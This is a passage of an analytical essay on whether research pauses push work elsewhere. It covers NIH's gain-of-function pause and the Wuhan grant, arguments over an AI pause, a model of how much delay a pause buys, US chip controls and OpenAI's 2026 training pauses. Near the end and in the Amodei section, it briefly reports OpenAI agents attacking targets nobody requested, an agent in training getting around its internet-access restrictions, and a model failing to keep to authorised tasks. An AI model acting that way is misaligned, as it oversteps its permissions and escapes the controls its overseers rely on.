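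After the pause ended, NIH reviewed the grant again under the new rules. In July 2018 it reached the same decision and kept the tenfold limit. NIH later concluded that an experiment in the year to May 2019 had exceeded the limit and that EcoHealth should have reported it immediately. EcoHealth submitted its report for that year in August 2021, nearly two years late. EcoHealth denies that the virus showed enhanced growth and says the results came from an experiment it had reported the year before, which NIH could neither confirm nor rule out. EcoHealth blamed the delay on NIH's online system, but the auditors found no evidence for this, and a report by the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) also rejected that explanation.

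That dispute is more relevant to NIH's later oversight than to the pause, which ended in December 2017. If the experiment took place in the year to May 2019, the pause was already over. If it was the one from the year before, it could have been done before or after the pause ended.

### What counted as gain-of-function research

The pause applied to projects that "may be reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible. People disagree about which viruses this included and what scientists could reasonably have anticipated. Whether the pause had a gap in its wording or NIH failed to enforce it depends on the answers to those two questions.

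NIH maintains that the Wuhan experiments fell outside the pause. Fauci told Paul in May 2021 that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research at the institute. As MIT Technology Review explains the reasoning, the team studied relatives of SARS, not SARS itself, to learn how dangerous they already were. It wasn't trying to make them more dangerous, and nobody could know beforehand whether a hybrid would be stronger or weaker than the original.

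Ebright considers this reading plainly wrong. He told U.S. Right to Know that the committee had let the research go ahead "in clear violation of the Pause", and that the conclusion that it was technically exempt was a deliberate misrepresentation. He points out that the government wrote "SARS viruses", which he takes to include the bat relatives. In *Written Testimony of Richard H. Ebright* (2024), submitted to a Senate committee, he says the work was gain-of-function research under the definition in force from 2014 to 2017. He says one hybrid's growth in mouse lungs increased 10,000-fold, a thousand times the increase at which the team should have stopped.

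Other scientists are divided. The fact-checking site PolitiFact interviewed several about one of the experiments, and some thought it was normal virology while others thought it was highly risky. PolitiFact also notes that the definition of gain of function has shifted over time, which contributes to misunderstandings. The auditors took no position because they considered the scientific question beyond their expertise.

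The later growth of a hybrid doesn't prove that NIH should have anticipated it in 2016, since reasonable forecasts can be wrong. Ebright has a stronger argument based on the purpose of the research. The team was looking for bat viruses that could infect people, and a mixture of parts from such viruses could plausibly grow better than the original. NIH considered this possible, since it wrote a rule to stop the work if it happened. But a possible outcome isn't necessarily a reasonably anticipated one, and the government never set a probability to separate the two.

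NIH's argument about SARS relatives also does not apply to the proposed MERS experiments, because those hybrids were to be based on the MERS virus itself, which the pause covered by name. For those experiments, NIH relied entirely on its judgement that the changes would not make the virus more dangerous.

This boundary may explain why the pause affected Baric and the Wuhan team differently. Baric's hybrid was based on the SARS virus, so the pause covered it at first, whereas the Wuhan team's was based on a bat virus. The team probably chose that virus because it collected and studied bat viruses, not to avoid the rule. But a pause that lists particular viruses still allows work on their close relatives, which in this case were probably less well understood.

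Either the pause was drafted with a gap, as NIH's reading implies, or it covered the work and NIH didn't enforce it, as Ebright's implies. The remedy would be a clearer rule or a stricter reviewer. Opponents of pauses can fairly cite the episode as evidence that a government may fail to stop even work it pays for, but not as evidence that stopping work in one place causes it to be done in another.

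### Level 2 in Wuhan and enhanced level 3 in North Carolina

The two laboratories used very different safeguards. Baric's team studied its hybrids at biosafety level 3 with extra precautions, including full protective suits, double gloves and respirators with their own powered air supply. The laboratory trained with local emergency crews and monitored its workers for infection. The team made a few errors over the years, and virus-carrying mice bit some of the scientists, but nobody became infected.

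The Wuhan team worked at biosafety level 2 for both its 2016 paper, on engineered versions of a single bat virus, and its 2017 paper, on hybrid viruses. Ebright compares the precautions at that level to those in an American dentist's office. Shi told MIT Technology Review that she had followed Chinese rules, which resembled the American ones. Her biosafety committee had recommended level 2 for laboratory tests and level 3 for animal experiments because nobody had confirmed that these bat viruses made people ill. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, agreed that the institute had broken no rules, because no enforceable standards existed. Baric said he would never argue for studying these viruses at level 2, because they could grow in human airway cells.

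If the pause displaced no research, both the leakage rate and risk-weighted leakage were zero, however unsafe the Wuhan laboratory was. The difference in safeguards still matters for two reasons.

If an experiment in Wuhan was ten times as hazardous as one in North Carolina, moving only 10% of the halted experiments there would have cancelled the benefit of the pause. Working at biosafety level 2 is also quicker and cheaper. Ebright estimates that it raised the Wuhan team's rate of progress by a factor of 10 to 20, all else being equal. That is a critic's rough figure, but even a tenfold increase would let a project with a tenth of the resources carry out as many experiments as the one that had stopped. Lax safeguards can therefore increase both the number of experiments that move abroad and the hazard of each.

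The difference also affects how much a pause reduces hazard when no work moves elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American project carries one unit of hazard and a Chinese project of the same size carries five. Pausing only the American project would remove one-sixth of the total hazard, while pausing only the Chinese one would remove five-sixths. The actual pause temporarily interrupted work at Baric's unusually careful laboratory, but the Wuhan project was allowed to continue after six weeks of questions.

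Nobody knows the true hazard ratio. Baric's hybrid was based on a virus that had killed 774 people, while the Wuhan hybrids came from viruses with no known human cases, so the hybrids did not pose the same danger. Strict containment can also fail. Ebright's testimony lists cases of researchers catching SARS in level 3 laboratories in Singapore and Beijing and in a level 4 laboratory in Taipei in 2003 and 2004.

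NIH could have reduced the hazard without stopping any research by making level 3 a condition of the grant. EcoHealth had described the institute in an application as an accredited level 3 laboratory, and some of the committee assumed the work would be done at that level. If NIH had cut off the money, the institute could perhaps have replaced the roughly $120,000 a year from Chinese sources and continued the work at level 2.

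### The separate question of how Covid-19 began

Nobody has established where the virus that causes Covid-19 came from. Advisers to the World Health Organization wrote in early 2026 that the investigation remained open and that critical data were missing, according to Truthdig's *NIH Files Reveal Broader Coronavirus Engineering Research Before COVID-19*. The Trump administration says the virus leaked from a laboratory in China, according to TAG24's *HHS and State Department curb virus research Trump blamed for Covid pandemic*. Ebright also argued for a research accident in his testimony. Baric has said he thinks natural spread from animals is the most likely cause, though he joined a call for a thorough investigation of the Wuhan laboratory. Even U.S. Right to Know, which is highly critical of the experiments NIH reviewed in 2016, accepts that the viruses in those experiments were too genetically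 different from the pandemic strain to have produced it.

Knowing the origin of SARS-CoV-2 would not show whether the pause displaced research. If the virus leaked from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, that would be evidence that work there was very hazardous, but the institute was studying bat coronaviruses long before the pause began in October 2014. If the virus spread naturally from animals, the pause might still have moved some experiments to Wuhan without causing an outbreak.

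### Records that would settle the matter

Comparing EcoHealth's original application with its later progress reports would show which experiments it had planned before the pause. Its budgets and agreements with the Wuhan institute would show whether money for laboratory work increased afterwards. Proving that officials moved work deliberately would require NIH messages from late 2014 or 2015 that discuss Wuhan as a way around the pause. The emails about the 2016 review are too late to show this and, if anything, suggest the opposite.

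The most useful records for testing substitution would be Baric's correspondence with Shi and the Wuhan team's applications to Chinese funders. Some of Baric's correspondence may yet become public. RealClearInvestigations' *COVID Cover-Up* (2026) reports that the US government has removed him from his NIH grants, and that his university has put him on leave and refused to cooperate with NIH officials seeking his emails. Neither Baric nor the head of the university answered the outlet's questions.

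The Wuhan team's laboratory notebooks would show when it ran its experiments. NIH asked EcoHealth for some of them in November 2021, and Daszak passed on the request in January 2022, according to U.S. Right to Know's *How Fauci's inner circle shielded the Wuhan Institute of Virology's U.S. collaborator*. The institute never supplied them. But NIH asked only for records supporting the reports for June 2017 to May 2019, a period that overlaps the pause by less than seven months. To find out whether the pause changed what the team did, investigators would need the notebooks from 2014 and 2015.

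## The argument that an AI pause would move development elsewhere

The dispute over Wuhan depends on whether work abroad began because of a pause or would have happened anyway. People arguing about AI often skip that question. When they say that a pause would send development to China, they may mean that American laboratories would move there, that Chinese laboratories would continue their work and win, or that less careful developers would take over work that careful firms had stopped. Each prediction needs different evidence, and the second does not describe displacement, because the Chinese laboratories would have done their work anyway.

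### Relocation, overtaking and going underground

According to the relocation argument, a pause would drive laboratories and researchers to a country without one. They would need a country where they could get enough specialised chips, electricity and money. The move must also be worth making before the pause is likely to end, and the home government must be unable or unwilling to punish those who leave. NIH punished Martin Cline, for example, but could not punish Eli Lilly.

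According to the overtaking argument, rivals would keep going and pass the country that stopped. The rival named is nearly always China. The argument assumes that the rival is close enough to catch up before the pause ends, that it can keep up its pace without the leader, and that being passed would be very bad. It doesn't assume that any work would move elsewhere. Chinese laboratories would be carrying out their own plans, which is continuation by others, like France's first nuclear test in 1960. If the Chinese government spent more on AI because the United States had stopped, only the extra work would be displacement.

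According to the underground argument, work would continue in secret or pass to less careful firms. This would require gaps in the pause's coverage or enforcement, and people who could use those gaps and get a lot of computing power. Work is displaced when these people do what they would otherwise have left to others, or when a restricted team moves its work to a hidden site. If a firm breaks the rule in its own building, the pause has prevented less work but hasn't displaced any. The hazard ratio is likely to be high when work is displaced in either of these ways.

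### Belrose's forecast of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. Later that year the AI researcher Nora Belrose used all three arguments in an essay against a pause. She thought governments would not agree on a global pause, because each could gain wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. She therefore asked what would happen if only some Western countries stopped.

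She predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would join laboratories in other countries, perhaps working remotely. She also expected illegal laboratories in the pausing countries to train their systems on hardware abroad to avoid detection, and governments outside the pause to promote their own AI research to leap ahead. If she is right about who would leave, the displaced work would be more hazardous than the work that stopped. But she offered these as plausible forecasts, some probably wrong, and did not estimate how many people would move.

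Belrose also assumed that if the leader paused, rivals would continue to progress at a "somewhat reduced pace". The argument depends heavily on how much they would slow down.

Some of her objections would apply even if no work moved, so evidence about leakage alone would not have changed her mind. She argued that safety researchers need powerful models to test their ideas on, and that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance suddenly when it ended. She opposed even a global pause, because she feared that a body strong enough to enforce it could become a permanent tyranny.

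### Anthropic and the White House in 2026

By 2026 some frontier AI developers were arguing for a slower pace. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, describes how much of its development work the company now delegates to AI and warns that systems able to build their successors might increase the risk of humans losing control. Scientific American reported that the company wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. But Anthropic saw much less value in a pause by one laboratory, because less cautious competitors would take the lead.

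The overtaking argument can also be made about companies. If one company stopped improving its models, some research would probably also be displaced to its rivals, because customers can switch to a competing AI model far more easily than a biologist can move a laboratory. Their money could then pay for extra research at those rivals.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He says he changed his mind because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He wants outside evaluators working inside every frontier company, an agreement among companies in democratic countries to limit the pace of progress, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. He insists that "pacing does not mean halting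 model training or technical progress". He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei accepts that China might overtake the United States, but he treats part of the American lead as time the country can use for safety. He acknowledges that the size of the lead limits how much democratic countries can slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). To protect the lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wants better protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model on the output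 of another (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

In a paper about 2028, Anthropic argues that tighter controls could give democracies a commanding lead over China and so avoid a neck-and-neck race, which it considers destabilising. A country that is barely ahead has little time for safety, so a pause that uses up the whole lead could leave both countries less careful afterwards.

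President Trump refused in September to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Reuters, cited by Kumari). Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. On this view, a smaller lead is itself a loss, even if the United States is still ahead when the pause ends.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions the premise that overtaking would be decisive. He asks which capabilities the lead is in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh these, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

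Amodei repeated his opposition to a full pause in November, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first of these reasons concerns development elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would favor a pause that included everyone who matters, and presumes that he wouldn't. This would be a good question for other opponents of a pause too, because anyone who would reject even that pause has an objection that evidence about displacement can't answer.

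### Whether rivals depend on American research

The director of the campaign group PauseAI US disagrees that an American pause would simply hand the lead to China. Speaking for herself rather than the organisation, she argued that America's competitors would have no new frontier research to imitate and would need longer to reach the same insights themselves. If so, a pause would slow development in other countries too, making leakage negative.

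*America First*, an essay from the summer of 2026, points out a tension in the usual case against pausing. Sometimes the same people say both that Chinese laboratories have progressed by copying American models and that China would overtake America if it stopped. If the first claim is largely true, the second is doubtful, because a laboratory that depends on the leader may not be able to move ahead once the leader stops. The essay calls this speculation and calls for measuring how much each foreign model derives from American ones. It also notes that American laboratories now use techniques pioneered by Chinese researchers, who evidently can do more than copy.

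ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese laboratories to a cyclist who saves effort by riding close behind the leader. Followers can distill the leaders' models, but they can also wait for training data to become cheaper, read about promising techniques or steal secrets. The article concludes that the United States could slow down and probably keep a lead, though a smaller one if it restricted its companies' computing power.

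Critics of a unilateral pause concede that China would slow somewhat without American research, but they expect the gap to keep closing. They expect the slowdown to come mostly in the early stages, when it matters less. Supporters can reply that a rival with nobody to chase may feel less need to hurry and might even pause too. It is hard to say how likely that is. The Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1985 partly to persuade the United States to stop too, but the United States declined.

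### How much delay a pause would buy

The effect of a pause depends heavily on the follower's speed. Suppose, as a simplification, that the follower is 4 months behind, both sides progress at the same steady pace, and the leader then stops completely for 6 months. If the follower keeps its pace, it reaches the leader's old position after 4 months and then advances the world frontier itself. The pause has delayed the frontier by 4 months, a third less than intended. A 24-month pause would also delay it by only 4 months, five-sixths less than intended.

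Now suppose that the follower works at half speed without the leader's results. It needs 8 months to catch up, so the 6-month pause holds in full. In general, if P is the length of the pause in months, g the gap and s the follower's speed as a fraction of its old pace:

delay at the end of the pause = P − (s × P − g)

The term in brackets is how far the follower has passed the leader's old position. If it is negative, the follower hasn't caught up and the delay is P.

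| Length of pause | Follower's speed | Delay to the world frontier | Share of intended delay lost | Follower's position when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Full | 4 months | One-third | 2 months ahead |
| 24 months | Full | 4 months | Five-sixths | 20 months ahead |
| 6 months | Half | 6 months | None | 1 month behind |
| 24 months | Half | 16 months | One-third | 8 months ahead |

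A pause can therefore achieve its full delay and still shrink the leader's lead. In the third row, AI development is delayed worldwide by the full six months, but the lead falls from four months to one. That outcome would satisfy someone who cares mainly about slowing AI down, but not someone who cares mainly about staying ahead of China.

Displacement causes none of the lost delay in the full-speed rows. In this model the leakage rate is the change in the follower's speed, or s − 1, which is zero at full speed and −50% at half speed. Leakage is positive only if the pause makes the follower faster. Suppose that money and researchers leaving the pausing country raised the follower's speed by half, a leakage rate of 50%. During a 6-month pause the follower would make nine months' progress and end up five months ahead of the pausing country, so the frontier would be delayed by only one month.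 Of the five lost months, two would be due to continuation by others and three to displacement.

*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States and would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. That implies China would advance at roughly one-third to two-thirds of the old pace. If the group is right, a 6-month American pause would hold the frontier in place throughout, but a 24-month pause would not, because China would catch up about halfway through. These estimates are the group's judgements, and China's actual lag may differ.

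Under the same model, a pause by one laboratory appears to do little. If the leading laboratory pauses while a competitor one month behind keeps working, the frontier is delayed by at most a month, however long the pause lasts. A pause by any other laboratory doesn't delay the frontier unless the leader was hurrying to stay ahead of it.

### What the model leaves out

A real follower would not work at one constant speed. It could keep learning from the leader's last models after the pause began, so it might close the gap quickly and slow down only once nobody was ahead of it. Suppose it worked at full speed for the first 4 months and at half speed after that. A 6-month pause would then delay the frontier by 5 months, and a 24-month pause would delay it by 14 months. The short pause would delay the frontier less than in the half-speed case, but the long one would delay it far more than the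 five-sixths loss suggests.

Another assumption in the model is that a pause stops both the development and the release of new AI models. If American companies stopped releasing AI models but kept developing them, their rivals would have less to copy while the Americans continued to advance. According to ChinaTalk, if copying and similar shortcuts give China about six months of progress, holding releases back for six months might leave the balance between the best available AI models about the same. This would protect the American lead, but it wouldn't slow the development of dangerous capabilities inside American laboratories.

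A partial slowdown would also set companies back less than the model suggests. Each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so ChinaTalk expects companies that lose a large share of their computing power to lose less ground than one might think.

A month of delay matters more at some stages of AI development than at others. Anthropic says that the length of task AI can reliably complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 4-month delay equals one doubling and a 24-month delay equals six, or a factor of 64. AI Futures Project thinks delay is most valuable late in development, when more capable AI can help with safety research and moving too fast is most dangerous. A country that used up its lead on an early pause might have none left for that stage.

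Companies would make up some of the delay after the pause. Belrose cites a trend of computing power per dollar doubling every two and a half years. If it continued, the same money would buy about 15% more computing power after 6 months and about 74% more after 24, so companies could move faster when they resumed. They might also prepare during the pause, as American and Soviet weapons laboratories did during the first nuclear test moratorium. Both countries tested heavily once it ended.

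Theft could make racing ahead less useful than the model implies. AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. If China can steal each new AI model, racing ahead would soon give China the same capabilities. Slowing down while improving security might even leave the United States with a larger lead when the most dangerous systems arrive.

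The model also leaves out safeguards and how people would use the extra time. It measures only when someone advances the frontier. If a careless follower reached the leader's old position during the pause, the world might be in more danger even though the frontier had not moved. But six months of good safety research could be worth having even if the lead shrank.

### Pausing alone and pausing together

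A country that pauses alone cannot directly rebut the argument that a rival will overtake it, but it can keep the pause shorter than the time the rival needs to catch up, slow the rival by restricting chips and copying, or be ready to resume if the rival gets close. AI Futures Project favours this kind of pacing if China won't cooperate. It thinks the approach could gain a year or so at most, the lower end of the year or two Amodei hopes for, but still considers it worthwhile. In an example with made-up numbers, full-speed development carries a 75% risk of AI permanently taking control, and careful American regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

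A government acting alone can do more to limit displacement by sending auditors into companies on its territory and protecting employees who report violations. AI Futures Project suggests that it could also require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers, leaving none for training new models. These measures would make restricted work hard to hide at large companies, though not at a small group renting chips abroad. The government could also penalise firms that moved restricted work overseas, as Trump's 2025 order on gain-of-function research did for institutions with federal grants.

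Much of the proposed safety regulation is milder than a pause and would hardly affect the race with China. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that such rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could still train one about 9.8 times as large. The argument that China would overtake America is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against testing requirements.

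A joint pause answers the argument that a rival would overtake the country that pauses, because the rival stops too. It also leaves developers fewer places to move to, although a treaty between the United States and China alone would not cover other countries with suitable data centres. Astral Codex Ten says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which is asking mainly for a treaty that China would also sign. But Pause AI has also said on its website that individual countries should pause now. Critics worry that a campaign could win an American pause but never get the treaty, which would make the race with China closer than before.

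A country can join a treaty and continue working in secret, so a joint pause prevents underground development only as far as each side can check on the other. Checking on another government is harder than auditing one's own companies, because a government can tamper with equipment and hide data centres. AI Futures Project thinks that countries forced to pause without preparation might each have to shut down most of their AI chips for a time. With better equipment for checking what chips are doing, countries could keep serving customers. The group believes that international agreements could provide years or even decades of extra time. But idle chips would pile up meanwhile, and development could restart very fast if the agreement collapsed.

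Measures such as tighter chip controls, which make it safer for one country to pause alone, may make a joint pause harder to agree on. China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay in which Amodei called for such controls as a Cold War script, according to Stan. The state newspaper China Daily called the American companies' plan an attempt "to blunt China's AI advance", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The newspaper also wrote that the two countries should cooperate on risks that neither can manage alone. Beijing seems willing to discuss the dangers but unwilling to accept a slowdown designed to keep China behind.

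The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. This work would be useful even if the two countries never agreed to pause, and governments may not have time to do it in an emergency. Without a way to check compliance, one country could sign a pause agreement and then train in secret. The other would be pausing alone without knowing it, and would have no reason to resume before its rival had passed it.

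## What has happened when AI work or computing was restricted in one place

No country seems to have paused frontier AI training by early December 2026. In the United States, the power to order such a pause exists only in proposed laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would let the government block dangerous models. The strongest, the SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most of the bill's other measures would start 18 months after it passed.

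Evidence about displacement therefore has to come from narrower restrictions. The largest is the US limit on selling advanced AI chips to China, which restricts a rival's equipment but not what its researchers may train. Singapore and Texas have restricted new data centres or their electricity supply, regardless of what the computers were used for. OpenAI and Anthropic have halted some of their own training, which is closest to a pause, but each company bound only itself and could resume when it chose.

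### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese companies have responded by smuggling chips into the country and renting computing power abroad. Analysts usually measure both in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's computing power. Smuggling grew from about 160,000 in 2024 to about 480,000 in 2025. The 90% range for the total is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

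Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power had been smuggled into China. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege were diverted or went missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered that figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected cases. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by what each was likely to sell in a year. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000. Some of the same chips may appear in both estimates, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems.

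Many of the allegations are still unproven, but Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. According to Gioino's *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress at the start of December 2026 that some of its chips had ended up in China. Two days later, he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted anything, The Korea Times reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

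The controls clearly caused this smuggling. Epoch AI notes that resellers may charge one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which few buyers would pay for a chip they could order legally. But smuggling is evasion rather than displacement, because the chips end up in the country the controls were meant to keep them from.

### Rented computing power

Renting computing power abroad does move the work. A data centre in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese company use them over the internet. In August 2026, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, described a common compromise in which companies train their models abroad and run them for customers at home, which requires less powerful chips than training.

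Renting advanced chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese companies until November 2026. US rules required a licence to sell the chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, and the US Commerce Department reminded exporters of this in May, according to Quartz (2026). But the rules did not generally stop the same company from renting them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new computing capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand on contracts of five to seven years.

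ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that by November 2026 Chinese companies were renting about 1.2 million H100-equivalents suitable for training the most advanced models. That was about a third of the computing power available to them for such training, and rentals of every kind made up about a fifth of their total computing power. These estimates are uncertain. In April ChinaTalk had put the rented share of the total at more than a third, before revising the figure with a new model. It also warned in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that its estimate of China's total, 2.8 million H100-equivalents, was reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

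ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of computing capacity added between January and October 2026 at data centres with likely Chinese tenants in Johor, southern Malaysia, and on the nearby Indonesian island of Batam. Former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found signs that four Chinese laboratories had trained six leading models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could obtain only by renting or smuggling them.

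Not all of this is displacement. ChinaTalk reports that the operator of the two largest Johor sites gets 69% of its revenue from a global company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Such a company would need some computers outside China even if it could buy any chip. The Straits Times' *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* adds that land, electricity and growing digital markets attracted both American and Chinese companies to the region. Only the computing that Chinese companies would otherwise have installed at home counts as displaced, and nobody has measured how much that is.

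### What the controls still prevented

In early November 2026, *China's AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, put US computing power for AI at roughly 16 times China's. Part of that gap would exist without export controls, because American companies have more money. But Chinese companies wanted more chips than they could get. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s, a more advanced version of the H100, for their own data centres in Southeast Asia. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them. ChinaTalk calculates that approval would have added about as much computing power as China rents in total.

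Chinese factories could not fill the gap either. The Hudson Institute cites an IFP estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. The main bottleneck is high-speed memory, according to Epoch AI research cited in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, an article on the Russian technology site ServerNews.

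The leakage rate depends on how much computing power China would have had without the controls. As an illustration, call its actual total one unit, of which it rents 0.2 abroad, and assume that the controls caused all of that renting. If China would otherwise have had four units at home, a quarter of the American total, the controls prevented 3.2 units there. The leakage rate is then 0.2 ÷ 3.2, or about 6%. If China would have had only two units, the rate is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or about 17%. The same calculation for computing power suited to frontier training, a third of which is rented, gives 10% and 25%. (Smuggled chips count as part of the computing power at home.)

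Even if the leakage rate was modest, the controls could still have left Chinese companies with enough rented chips to build strong models. The controls affected AI development less than they affected computing power, because companies that are behind can also learn by copying.

### The rental rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted chip rentals as well. Its rule requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100-equivalents. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

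Four days earlier, Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reported that some Chinese companies were contacting foreign data centres to reserve capacity before the United States acted. American weapons laboratories had similarly rushed to carry out a last series of nuclear tests before the halt of 1958.

Early signs suggest that rented computing power is hard to replace quickly. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters report of 26 November that the Chinese developer Zhipu was late with its next large model, GLM-5.5. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027. A person familiar with another developer, Moonshot, said that losing all its foreign computing power could stretch the time between major releases from about six months to more than a year. Meanwhile, data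 centres in Asia have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The rule can't explain all of Zhipu's delay, though. It took effect only a week before the Reuters report, and existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission. Zhipu should already have finished much of the training for a model due in November. American companies had also begun blocking distillation of their models, which may have slowed Zhipu.

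ChinaTalk estimates that for every 10% of China's rented computing power that the rule stops, growth in the country's frontier computing power will be delayed by a little over a month by the end of 2028. It is uncertain how much the rule will stop. It exempts computers used only for commercial recommendation systems, which choose the next video for a user, and ChinaTalk worries that companies could stretch this exemption. The rule as written also doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company that loses access to rented chips in Johor could try to rent some in Virginia.

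Export controls are an imperfect model for a pause on American laboratories, because Chinese companies moved their training abroad with their own government's tolerance, while an American company that did so would be defying the government that controls the export of its chips. The Chinese case does show that developers can run large training projects from another country, and that a government can act against this if most of the chips come from its own companies.

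### Data centres in Singapore and Johor

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and relaxed the halt in 2022. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, then became one of the busiest places in the world to build them. A data centre in Johor can serve customers in Singapore almost as well as one in the city, so construction appears to have been easy to displace.

The dates make it much less clear that Singapore's halt pushed data centres to Johor. Structure Research, a research firm cited by 华尔街见闻, found that Johor's contracted data-centre capacity was below 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 and later exceeded 2.3 gigawatts. (Contracted capacity includes space that customers have reserved but operators have not finished building.) At least about five-sixths of the later total was therefore contracted more than a year after Singapore relaxed its halt.

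The halt could have had a delayed effect. A company that could not expand in Singapore in 2021 might have spent two years finding land and electricity in Johor before it signed a contract. Once the first data centres had brought power lines and skilled workers to the area, others may have followed for that reason alone.

But by 2024 developers had another strong reason to build in Johor, because Chinese companies wanted to rent chips that they could not import. ChinaTalk reports that three Johor sites hold about 94% of the computing power that Epoch AI tracks at foreign sites linked to Chinese tenants. Much of Johor's recent growth is therefore better evidence of displacement by American chip controls than by Singapore's halt.

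Calculating a leakage rate for the halt would also require an estimate of how much capacity Singapore would have approved without it. The best evidence would be applications that companies withdrew or never submitted, especially if the same companies later built in Johor. Without such records, it is reasonable to think that the halt moved some early projects across the strait, but not that it caused the whole boom.

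### The pause on Texas grid approvals

In August 2026 Texas paused approvals for new projects seeking to connect to its electricity grid. There seems to be no record of a data-centre project leaving the state because of this, but four months is too short to conclude much. A developer with land and contracts in Texas will often do better to wait than to start again elsewhere, and one that does leave may not announce it until it has secured a new site.

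A count of new projects in other states would not show displacement either, because companies were already building data centres across the country. Better evidence would be a developer that withdrew its request in Texas and then applied for a similar amount of power elsewhere, particularly if it told its lenders or shareholders that the pause was the reason.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

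OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, after the attack by its agents the month before. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it announced a broader pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools, after an agent in training had got around restrictions on its internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to authorised tasks in internal tests.

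If work moved to rivals, they should have hired OpenAI's staff, won its customers or put more people and chips into their own models because OpenAI had stopped. No public record seems to show that rivals did any of this. Customers had little reason to leave over the August pause, since OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra gave them a better reason to leave, but companies rarely explain publicly why they change suppliers.

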